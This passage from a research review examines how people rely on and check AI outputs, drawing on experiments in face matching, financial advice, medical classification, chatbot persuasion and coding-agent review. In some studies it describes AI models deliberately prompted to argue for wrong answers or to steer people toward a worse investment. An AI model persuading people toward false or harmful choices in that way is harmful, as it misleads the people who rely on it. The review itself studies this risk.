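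The equal influence is weak evidence about whether distrust protects anyone. The shares of volunteers who distrusted each source differed by only about ten percentage points, so even if everyone who distrusted a source had ignored its labels, the group averages would hardly have differed. Howard and colleagues compared groups and did not relate each volunteer's trust to that volunteer's answers.

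Howard and colleagues showed that labels can shift judgements without clearly reducing people's ability to tell matching faces from mismatched ones. The d', a measure of that ability, was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with "different people" labels and 1.24 with "same person" labels, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before they called two faces the same person. Fysh and Bindemann had proposed in an earlier study that labels draw attention away from the faces, but Howard and colleagues took their own result as evidence against this.

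Their d' measures how well people judged the faces, but recalculating it for how well they judged the labels gives a similar result. Averaged over the two kinds of pair, volunteers accepted about 77.5% of correct labels and 29.5% of incorrect ones. Volunteers who saw no labels would have given answers that matched 75.5% of the correct labels and 24.5% of the incorrect ones. The labels therefore lowered d' from 1.38 to 1.29 and c from 0 to −0.11. A person who copied one label in 14 and otherwise judged the faces as usual would produce almost the same figures, so the results could reflect either a slightly lower threshold for accepting labels or occasional copying. The estimates of d' are also too imprecise to rule out a fall of 0.15.

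### Reliance under time pressure

Circumstances can also change reliance without changing attitudes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer after the faces disappeared, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

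The system raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The gain was about 15 percentage points for faces shown for 2 seconds and 12 points for faces shown for 10 seconds. People changed more of their answers under the shortest time limit, partly because more of their first answers were wrong and the system contradicted them more often. Hua and colleagues also expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors, but found no reliable increase. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so they could easily have missed an increase.

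The published counts suggest that participants were poor at telling when the system was right. When it contradicted their first answer, they switched to its answer about 49% of the time if it was correct and 40% of the time if it was incorrect. Because they could not look at the faces again, they had to rely mostly on their memory and how sure they had felt. They would have done better to switch every time, since the system was far more accurate than they were. Hua and colleagues did not report a measure of trust, so the experiment does not show whether more trusting participants switched more often.

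### Investment advice

Outside face matching, Musso and Kappes's (2023) poster *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 138 and 578 people, on preferences between human and AI advisers. Participants decided how much to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and made a final decision. They did this 32 times in one experiment and 26 in the other, with real incentives.

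The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the adviser's. Someone who first invests $100, sees advice to invest $200 and settles on $143 has given the advice a weight of 0.43. This was the average weight in the first experiment. Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for humans), but they gave AI advice about as much weight as human advice. Their stated intention to take the advice was a better predictor of what they did than their preference between advisers.

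People who strongly preferred one kind of adviser still gave its advice more weight. The researchers' 2024 abstract, also titled *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, says these people "integrated information better" from their preferred source. "More" would be safer than "better", because the weight of advice measures how much people relied on it, not whether it was good. Someone who follows good and bad advice equally can have a high weight. These experiments therefore show that an average preference for humans need not reduce the use of AI, but they do not show whether people who favour AI are better or worse at recognising its mistakes.

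A more recent experiment, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), shows why the quality of the advice matters. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. As in the work of Howard and colleagues, a reason for distrust did not make people harder to sway. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that it was provided by a bank with an interest in their choice.

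### Why the results differ

Five of the experiments related each person's view of AI to how that person handled its outputs.

| Experiment | AI wrong | What the questions were about | When people answered | People with a more favourable view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson and colleagues | 50% | AI in general | After the task | Lower d', no reliable difference in threshold |
| Beck and colleagues | 57% | AI and automation in general | A week before | Lower threshold, probably lower d' |
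| Shaw and Nave | About half | Trust in AI | After the task | Repeated more wrong answers, effect on d' unclear |
| Carragher and colleagues | 5% | This system | Before using it | Lower threshold, higher accuracy, effect on d' unclear |
| Mueller and colleagues | 0% | AI in general | After the task | No detectable difference in accuracy |

The AI's error rate can explain why people with favourable attitudes were more accurate in one experiment and less accurate in others, as with the earlier sceptic and enthusiast. The two teams that asked for people's views before the task, Beck and colleagues and Carragher and colleagues, got opposite results for accuracy. In both experiments, though, people with favourable attitudes accepted more correct outputs and more incorrect ones.

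The error rate does not so easily explain the result of Pearson and colleagues, because a lower d' with the same threshold is a disadvantage at any error rate. Carragher and colleagues measured d' too imprecisely to confirm or contradict Pearson's result, and Mueller and colleagues could not measure d'.

Another possible explanation is that people's reliance on a system depends on their trust in that system and only a little on their general attitude toward AI. This would explain why Carragher and colleagues found a clear link and Mueller and colleagues found none. But Pearson and colleagues did find a link with general attitudes, and so did Beck and colleagues. Mueller and colleagues may also have found no link because their sample was small. They tested 56 people, and it would take about 260 to have an 80% chance of detecting a link as weak as the one Pearson and colleagues reported.

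What participants knew about the AI's accuracy may also matter. Lee and See suggest that general predispositions have the most influence when people know little about a machine. Participants in the experiment by Pearson and colleagues did not know how often the guidance was right, so they may have relied on their feelings about AI, whereas Mueller and colleagues told their participants that the system was almost perfect. But people who know a system's accuracy can still differ in how much they trust it. Everyone in the main analysis by Carragher and colleagues knew that the system was 95% accurate, and 30 of the 160 still did not trust it to help them.

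Feedback and stakes are unlikely to explain why Pearson and colleagues and Carragher and colleagues reached different results, because both experiments gave feedback on only three examples before the main task and paid a small fixed sum. There is too little evidence to tell whether either factor changes the effect of attitude. Shaw and Nave tested feedback only in combination with payment. Musso and Kappes used real incentives but did not measure whether people could tell good advice from bad. None of the participants faced consequences like those a border officer would face for letting an impostor through.

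A direct test would ask people for their views of AI in general and of the system they were about to use, then give them the same task at several error rates. This would be laborious with accurate systems. At an error rate of 5%, a participant would have to judge 400 pairs of faces to see 20 errors, ten times as many pairs as participants judged with the system's help in the study by Carragher and colleagues.

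## Experiments that try to change trust, vigilance or incentives

Researchers have tried to help people catch an AI's errors by warning, teaching or paying them, changing their attitude, or telling them how often the AI is right. Several of these measures changed how readily people accepted the AI's outputs, but few improved people's ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. None of the experiments shows that a change of attitude caused an improvement.

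### Why measured attitudes cannot settle the cause

A third factor may explain why people who trust AI catch fewer of its errors. For example, people who dislike effortful thinking may both welcome a machine that thinks for them and check its work badly. If so, making them less trusting would not make them better checkers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, were best at resisting an AI's persuasion. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, however, need for cognition was only weakly related to trust, so it cannot explain much of the link between trust and missed errors in those experiments.

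In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people who followed more of an AI's incorrect advice reported more trust in healthcare AI afterwards, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42. They may have followed the advice because they already trusted AI, or failing to notice the errors may have led them to trust it.

One of these experiments suggests that a few minutes of working with an AI raised the trust people reported in healthcare AI generally, even though the AI gave wrong advice on one case in six. People who had worked with the AI rated their trust at 6.2 or 6.3 out of 9 on average, depending on whether they had read a warning. Those randomly assigned to work without it averaged 5.8.

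To separate these explanations, researchers have to change trust or attitude in a randomly chosen group, so that the groups are otherwise alike on average. They also have to check that trust changed, because otherwise a lack of effect on performance isn't evidence about the effect of trust. And they have to measure responses to both correct and incorrect outputs. A warning may improve performance without changing trust, for example by telling people what to look for.

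### An instruction to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had 131 people classify 216 images alone and, on a later day, 216 images with advice from a supposed AI. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, while others sorted pictures of faces and objects into real and fake. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then fell to about 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of 24 images before returning to 90%.

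Before the session with advice, one randomly chosen group read that the AI was very good at the task, made some errors and was worth using. The other group also read that some errors could be obvious, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau estimated d' with a Bayesian version of signal detection theory. The model starts with a broad range of possible values, assumes that people in a group vary around a group average, and gives more weight to the values that fit the responses. It produces a range of plausible values rather than a single figure, and the range is wider when there are fewer responses. This is useful because only about a fifth of the advice was incorrect.

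The d' in the study measures how well people classified the images. The researchers subtracted each person's d' without advice from their d' with it, first for all the images and then separately for those with correct and incorrect advice. TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, describes the analysis more loosely as measuring how well people distinguished correct from incorrect advice.

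| Change in d' for classifying images | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Correct advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Incorrect advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The abstract's conclusion that the sceptical instruction worsened performance is too strong. The overall difference is 0.04, and the plausible ranges for the two groups overlap almost entirely. The results also varied across the four versions of the experiment, and the sceptical group did better in one. The clearest difference is that the sceptical group gained about 0.13 less from correct advice. It also lost about 0.07 less from incorrect advice in the model's direct comparison, but that difference could be zero.

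These figures can be converted into the ability to judge the advice itself. Let D₁ be a person's d' for the images when the advice is correct, and D₀ their d' when it is incorrect. If the person leans toward neither category of image, then z(H) = D₁/2 and z(F) = −D₀/2, so:

d' for the advice = (D₁ + D₀) ÷ 2

c for the advice = −(D₁ − D₀) ÷ 4

The sceptical instruction lowered D₁ by 0.13 and raised D₀ by 0.07, which lowered d' for the advice by about 0.03 and raised c by about 0.05. People became very slightly more reluctant to accept advice and no better at telling when it was wrong. The raw acceptance rates did not differ between the groups.

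Reported trust fell, and distrust rose, once the AI's accuracy had dropped well below 75%. The abstract states the reverse, but the results section and the account from TRR 318 both report that trust fell. Trust did not recover when the advice improved, but participants then judged the images about as well as they had at the start. Their sensitivity (d') was about 2.0 before the bad advice, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards.

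The instruction made no overall difference to reported trust, so comparing the two groups cannot show the effect of lower trust. People who reported more trust had a lower d' for the images, much as Pearson and colleagues found for people with fewer worries about AI. But Peters and Scharlau asked about trust during the task, so this correlation has the same possible explanations as the others.

### Warnings of AI error

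Vicente and Matute, at the University of Deusto in Spain, used an easier task in their experiments. Participants played clinicians diagnosing a fictitious disease by deciding whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. They classified 60 samples with an AI's advice and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60, always on samples with the same 60:40 split between the two colours, so its errors formed a consistent bias.

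In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the next two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, some participants received a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes, and the others received no warning. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's incorrect advice, and how often they accepted its correct advice on samples with the opposite 60:40 split. The values of d' and c come from these averages.

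| Experiment and message | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 93% | 13% | 2.60 | −0.17 |
| 1: "80% correct" | 94% | 20% | 2.40 | −0.36 |
| 1: no accuracy information | 95% | 29% | 2.20 | −0.55 |
| 2: general warning | 94% | 17% | 2.51 | −0.30 |
| 2: no warning | 94% | 30% | 2.09 | −0.51 |
| 3: general warning | 95% | 32% | 2.11 | −0.59 |
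| 3: no warning | 97% | 35% | 2.27 | −0.75 |

In the first two experiments, people who read about errors rejected more incorrect advice and accepted almost as much correct advice. Both d' and c rose, as happens when people copy the AI less. Copying less is a plausible explanation because the samples were easy. In the third experiment, people without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI gave the other participants wrong advice. Someone that skilled would have to copy about one answer in three to accept 35% of the wrong advice.

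Copying is only part of the explanation, because some people had evidently learned the AI's mistake as if it were a rule and kept making it after the AI was switched off. In the final part of the third experiment, 24% of unwarned participants' answers repeated the AI's old error, compared with 15% of warned participants' answers and 6% of answers from people who had never had its advice.

The evidence that warnings help is mixed. The third experiment used nearly the same procedure as the second, but found no reliable difference between warned and unwarned people while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute also conclude from the first experiment that stating the error rate works better than stating the accuracy rate. The averages differed in that direction, but not significantly.

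It is also unclear whether the warnings worked by lowering trust. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned people reported almost the same trust in healthcare AI (6.24 and 6.31). In the second, warned people were more likely to say they had noticed errors (93% compared with 82%), but their estimates of the error rate were not reliably higher. The warning may have prompted them to look for errors without making them think less of AI. By contrast, in experiments by Kim and Song that the paper cites, people who received information about an AI's performance both reported less trust and accepted fewer of its recommendations.

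### Lessons and payment

A lesson about AI can make people reject more correct outputs without clearly helping them reject incorrect ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of final-year school students a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the incorrect recommendations, and the text did not significantly reduce that share. The text did make students reject more of the correct recommendations, according to a summary from the University of Warwick.

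If the students who read the text accepted as many incorrect recommendations as the others but fewer correct ones, they became more suspicious (a higher threshold) and worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones (a lower d'). Knowing that language models make mistakes does not help a student much with a particular puzzle unless the student can also check the solution. Other lessons may do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students regulated their use of a language model better in a science task after an AI-literacy lesson.

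Brief lessons can also change reported trust. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested two lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions, an animation and a set of images, on Australian adults without a university education. People who saw either one reported less trust in ChatGPT and were less inclined to ask it higher-risk questions, but no less inclined to ask lower-risk ones. The trial measured trust and intentions, so it does not show whether either lesson made people better at recognising wrong answers.

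Payment appears to help a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Monetary incentives raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. People also admitted not knowing more often (8%, up from 3%). Because the model was usually wrong, people could have become more accurate just by rejecting more of its answers, so the improvement does not show that they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Shaw and Nave did find that people got better at this, but they combined payment with feedback on each answer.

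### Attempts to change attitudes directly

The most direct way to test whether attitude is the cause is to make some people more favourable to AI and others less so. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tried this with radiologists who read mammograms, in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. Before the task, three groups each watched a different video, in which authorities on medical AI discussed its potential, its pitfalls or both. A control group saw no video.

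Each radiologist then scored both breasts in 15 cases on a standard scale, and could click to see a suggested score for each breast from a supposed AI. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong by one or two points. Across this study and a companion study of explanations, radiologists gave the right score 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. The videos did not significantly affect the radiologists' errors.

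This is weak evidence that attitude does not matter. The two studies divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, or about 13 per group. The researchers list no measure of attitude after the video, so it is unclear whether the videos changed anyone's mind. A brief talk may do little to change the views of experienced professionals.

The measure of error may also have hidden an effect. In a similar comparison, between radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the average errors were 0.06 and 0.05 points. Averages that small are possible only if scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. Half the incorrect suggestions were too high and half too low, so if the researchers compared the videos the same way, they could have missed a real change in reliance.

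In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists received different introductory tutorials before using an AI to assess lung nodules on CT scans. The type of tutorial did not significantly affect their assessments. It had little room to do so, since the radiologists changed their follow-up advice in only 12 of 140 assessments after seeing the AI's output.

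A convincing test would have to be much larger. Suppose each point of attitude lowers d' by 0.15, as the estimate from Pearson and colleagues suggests, and a video shifts attitudes by half a point. The groups would then differ by only 0.075 in d'. If d' varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.7, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

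### Telling people how accurate the AI is

People respond more clearly to information about the system they are using. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five episodes, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them.

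GPT-4 made the guesses, but the researchers chose the episodes to create three advisers, which were right in one, two or three of five episodes. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Half of the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

When an adviser was right only 20% of the time, people who did not know this followed it often enough to end up less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this loss. An adviser that was right 60% of the time improved accuracy by about the same amount whether or not people knew how good it was. An adviser that was right 40% of the time did not improve accuracy in either case.

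Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people switch to the AI's guess if they expect it to be more accurate than their own. For example, someone who is right 35% of the time and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will follow it. If the AI is actually right 20% of the time, following it lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points, and telling them the true figure prevents the loss. If it is actually right 60% of the time, they learn nothing new from the figure. Participants' stated expectations fitted this account, since they overestimated the weaker advisers' accuracy. The researchers asked most participants for their expectations after the task, but asked smaller groups beforehand and rewarded them for correct estimates.

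This experiment comes closer than the attitude studies to showing that trust affects behaviour, because disclosing the AI's accuracy directly changes how accurate people expect it to be. However, the experiment is more about how readily people accept the AI's guesses than about how well they tell correct guesses from incorrect ones. People can use a single accuracy figure to decide how often to follow an adviser, but not to identify which of its guesses are wrong. The result also concerns a mistaken expectation about one system, so it does not show that people would have done better if they had liked AI less.

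### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people soon stop following an assistant that is always wrong, as they would if they could recognise errors by themselves. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

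In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the model persuaded the participant in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Model previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
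|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who received feedback relied less on a model that had been wrong, but the model's record made no reliable difference for people who received none. The percentages were lower in the third experiment because the final question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, whereas the first two experiments used questions people were unsure about. The third experiment is the strongest evidence for the effect of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned feedback among its 420 participants.

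Reported trust followed much the same pattern. In the first experiment, people rated the reliability of a model that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7, and one that had always been right at 4.1. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the ratings were 3.9 and 4.5, which is not a reliable difference. People sensed that the unhelpful model made more errors, but they were just as likely to follow it. Trust also started high, before people had evidence that the model was accurate, and fell when feedback exposed errors.

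All this happened even though the instructions warned participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and told them to think critically. A general warning evidently gives little protection when people cannot check the answers and the adviser argues well. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded people 42% of the time, compared with 17% for simply stating the answer.

Losing trust did not make people better at recognising false arguments. In the final conversations of the first experiment, the model persuaded people 76% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 82% when it argued for a false one, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. Those who had learned to distrust an unhelpful model did no better than those with a helpful one, and by one measure did worse. Feedback on the model's record had changed how readily people accepted its answers.

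People could discriminate between correct and incorrect answers when they knew more about the question. Their first conversations with the model were about questions they had answered confidently. Across the first two experiments, the model persuaded them in these conversations 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a d' of about 0.8. They had no experience with the model yet, so the difference must have come from their knowledge of the question and the quality of the model's arguments.

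These experiments show how trust in one adviser responds to evidence, and do not measure general attitudes toward AI. The model they use tries to persuade people, which makes it harder to resist than a prediction without reasons, and it is right far less often than most everyday assistants. But the lack of feedback is realistic, because people often ask an AI about things they do not know and may learn much later, or never, whether its answer was right.

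### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to stop asking people to judge the AI's output. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

If everyone's errors are independent, and both people are right with probability p and the AI with probability a, the procedure is right with probability

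pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. The table compares the procedure with three ways of using advice, for people who are right 70% of the time on their own. "Typical reliance" means that when advice contradicts their own answer, people adopt it 34% of the time if it is correct and 20% of the time if it is incorrect. These are the averages in the ten datasets the researchers pooled.

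| Procedure | Right when the AI is 90% accurate | Right when the AI is 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Person ignores the AI's advice | 70% | 70% |
| Person shows typical reliance | 78% | 68% |
| Person copies all the advice | 90% | 50% |
| Independent answers, second person breaks ties | 87% | 70% |

When an AI gives advice, accuracy depends heavily on how much the person trusts it, but nobody has to decide whether to trust it when the person and the AI answer independently. In a two-choice task, an AI that performs at chance cannot lower the combined result below what one person would achieve alone, though an AI that performs worse than chance can.

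The measured gain was smaller than in this example. Across the ten datasets, independent answers were right 4.45 percentage points more often than answers given with AI advice, and the gain in individual datasets ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points. The gain over advice was largest, at 8 points, for the people who did worst alone, and was 1.9 points for the best performers. The procedure also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving the fake hotel reviews, where people working alone did little better than chance and so made poor tie-breakers.

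The gain came from accepting the AI's answer more often, which raised overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time if it was right and 53% of the time if it was wrong. These shares give a d' of about 0.48, so the second person's ability to separate correct from incorrect answers was almost the same as that of people who saw the AI's advice (0.43). But c was about −0.31, compared with 0.63 for those people, which means the second person accepted the AI's answer much more readily.

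The procedure therefore does worse than advice when the AI is wrong, by about 12 percentage points. It suits tasks in which the AI is usually right and all errors are about equally bad, but could be a poor choice where the AI's rare errors are the most dangerous. It also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for these disagreements, as when a senior doctor settles a difference between a trainee and an AI. The procedure works best for questions with a few fixed answers, since two independently written reports will rarely match.

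Trust could still affect the result indirectly. The researchers calculated the procedure's accuracy from judgements that people had already made without AI, so none of those people knew that an AI would also answer. In practice, someone who thinks highly of the AI might put less effort into their own answer because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. And if people who like AI are less skilled at the task, hiding the AI's answers will not improve their skill.

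## What people do while they check: attention, effort and confidence

If trusting an AI makes people copy its answers or examine them less closely, they should show signs of this while they work, such as paying little attention to errors, putting little effort into checking or being highly confident in wrong answers. Researchers have found some of these signs, but few also measured trust. Two studies that measured both had different results. In a survey, workers with more confidence in AI for a task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. In an experiment, people with more confidence in an AI were no more likely than others to overlook gaps in its advice.

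### Attention to an AI's errors

*Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) tested whether an AI's errors change how people distribute their visual attention. At Paderborn University, 51 students learned rules for sorting shapes into types A and B. In each trial of the main task, they saw two shapes with a single letter between them, presented as an AI's classification of both. The letter was right for both shapes, one or neither. The shapes flickered, either together or up to a tenth of a second apart. Students reported which had flickered first, then judged whether the classification was right for each shape.

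The flicker task measures attention through a theory in which objects race for a place in short-term memory. Capacity, written C, is the total speed at which a person processes the objects. Weight, written w, is the share of that capacity one object receives. If both shapes receive equal shares, the chance of reporting the right order when the flickers are t seconds apart is

1 − ½e^(−Ct/2)

A person with more capacity therefore makes fewer mistakes about the order, and a shape with more weight tends to seem first.

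Errors did not attract extra attention. When the AI was right about one shape and wrong about the other, the wrongly classified shape had a weight of 0.50 (plausible range 0.49 to 0.51), so the two shared attention equally. Capacity was 112 objects per second when both classifications were right and 106 when both were wrong. By the formula above, this difference would lower the share of right answers about flickers 17 milliseconds apart from 80% to 79%. The plausible range for the difference in capacity, −2 to 14, includes zero, so the abstract's statement that misclassifications reduce capacity is too firm. Students with a larger difference in capacity did not judge the classifications better (correlation 0.04).

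In an earlier experiment, 32 students sorted shapes without AI classifications and gave slightly less attention to the shapes that were harder to sort (a weight of 0.45). Peters and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the short time limit may have drawn attention to the easier shapes.

The researchers asked about trust and distrust six times during the main experiment but left the answers out of their analysis, so the results do not show whether people with more trust pay less attention to errors. The students also knew that the AI was imaginary.

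*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) measured trust and gaze in people who read health information labelled as coming from an AI or a human. They paid less attention to the label when it named an AI. This finding is about attention to the source, not to errors in the information.

### Initial bias, caution and evidence

A favourable view of AI could affect a decision before a person considers any evidence, or it could affect how they weigh the evidence. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) used a sequential-sampling model to separate these possibilities. In this type of model, evidence builds up unevenly, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. The starting point represents initial bias, the distance between the boundaries represents caution, and the drift rate represents how fast the evidence builds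 up and toward which boundary. Researchers estimate all three from people's choices and response times.

The 102 participants, university students in Colombia, read 30 hypothetical scenarios and used a slider to show whether they would ask an AI or a person for guidance. They had almost no initial bias (their average starting point was 0.52, where 0.5 is neutral). The drift rate was −1.26 for factual questions, toward AI, and 0.70 for social questions, toward people. Preferences therefore depended mainly on the kind of question, rather than on a general lean toward AI or a difference in caution.

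In Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas's experiment, students chose whom to ask but never saw an answer. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people defer to AI on factual questions without enough scrutiny, as the researchers suggest they may. The researchers inferred trust from the students' choices and did not test how it affects checking. They also report a correlation of 0.74 between drift rate and confidence, but this is weak support for the model because the choice and the confidence rating came from the same slider.

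Researchers could learn more about over-reliance from this method if people had to accept or reject real outputs. A starting point closer to "accept" would lower the acceptance threshold (c). Less caution would make people decide more hastily and reduce their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (d'). Researchers could then test which of these changes is associated with a favourable attitude.

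### Critical thinking at work

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one, for example by checking the AI's facts against another source. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks.

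The survey measured trust in two ways. People rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do each task, and at the end they answered six questions about their overall trust in generative AI. The table shows the regression coefficients as changes in the odds that someone reported critical thinking, with the other measures held fixed.

| Measure | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
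|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI for this task (one point out of five) | 50% lower |
| Confidence in doing the task without AI (one point) | 30% higher |
| Confidence in evaluating the AI's output (one point) | 36% higher |
| General tendency to reflect on work (one standard deviation) | 68% higher |
| General trust in generative AI (one standard deviation) | 1% lower, not reliable |

Someone with a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking would have a 42% chance if their confidence in the AI for that task were one point higher. General trust in AI made almost no difference to this chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the confidence ratings for individual tasks may already account for its effect. If people who trust AI in general are also more confident in it on particular tasks, holding that confidence fixed will hide this effect. People with more general trust did report that AI reduced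 the effort of several kinds of thinking, including evaluation.

Trust was only one of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically. In their written answers, 83 of the 319 participants mentioned trust in AI or reliance on it, 55 said the task was trivial, and 44 said they lacked time. One sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little time left to consider its answers. Another 58 participants said they had difficulty inspecting the output, often because they did not know enough about the subject.

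These findings come from people's own accounts of their thinking. Lee and colleagues found that some participants confused less effort overall with less critical thinking, especially when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. The survey did not establish whether the outputs were correct, so checking less may have been reasonable if people were more confident in AI on tasks it does well. Checking little could also keep people's confidence high, and Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish a cause.

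### Checks that could not expose the error

Time and activity are imperfect signs of careful checking. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent on the task did not explain why people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed more directly how people can check an AI's work and still miss its mistakes, in *Looks Fine to Me*.

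Researchers asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the supplied tests fail. In the last two, it had a "silent defect", an error that the supplied tests did not catch. According to the instructions, these tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the problem. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

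The table shows what went wrong with the 43 defects that participants failed to fix.

| What happened | Defects |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| The participant checked for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| The participant's check exposed the defect, but they did not realise it | 5 |
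| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, the participant did more than the task required. Most of these failures came from checks that could not reveal the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

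Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. But finding a defect creates more work, so some of the extra time may be a result of success rather than its cause. Gaze and heart-rate measures did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

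Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which did not predict success. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants learned their results after the first three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before (in 92% and 91% of cases), but more of the checks exposed the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

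Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task the AI had done correctly came in between. This fits the idea that an AI's success makes people complacent. But the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

The researchers do not report a measure of trust in the agent. Participants' confidence in the finished code is not a substitute, because a person could distrust the agent and still be confident after running the wrong tests. The share of defects fixed cannot be converted into d' because it does not show how often people doubted correct code.

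### Confidence in an AI and gaps in its advice

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) measured people's confidence in an AI before they used its advice. Participants planned events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and some saw a plan written by ChatGPT. The researchers had removed important steps from this plan to see whether people would add them.

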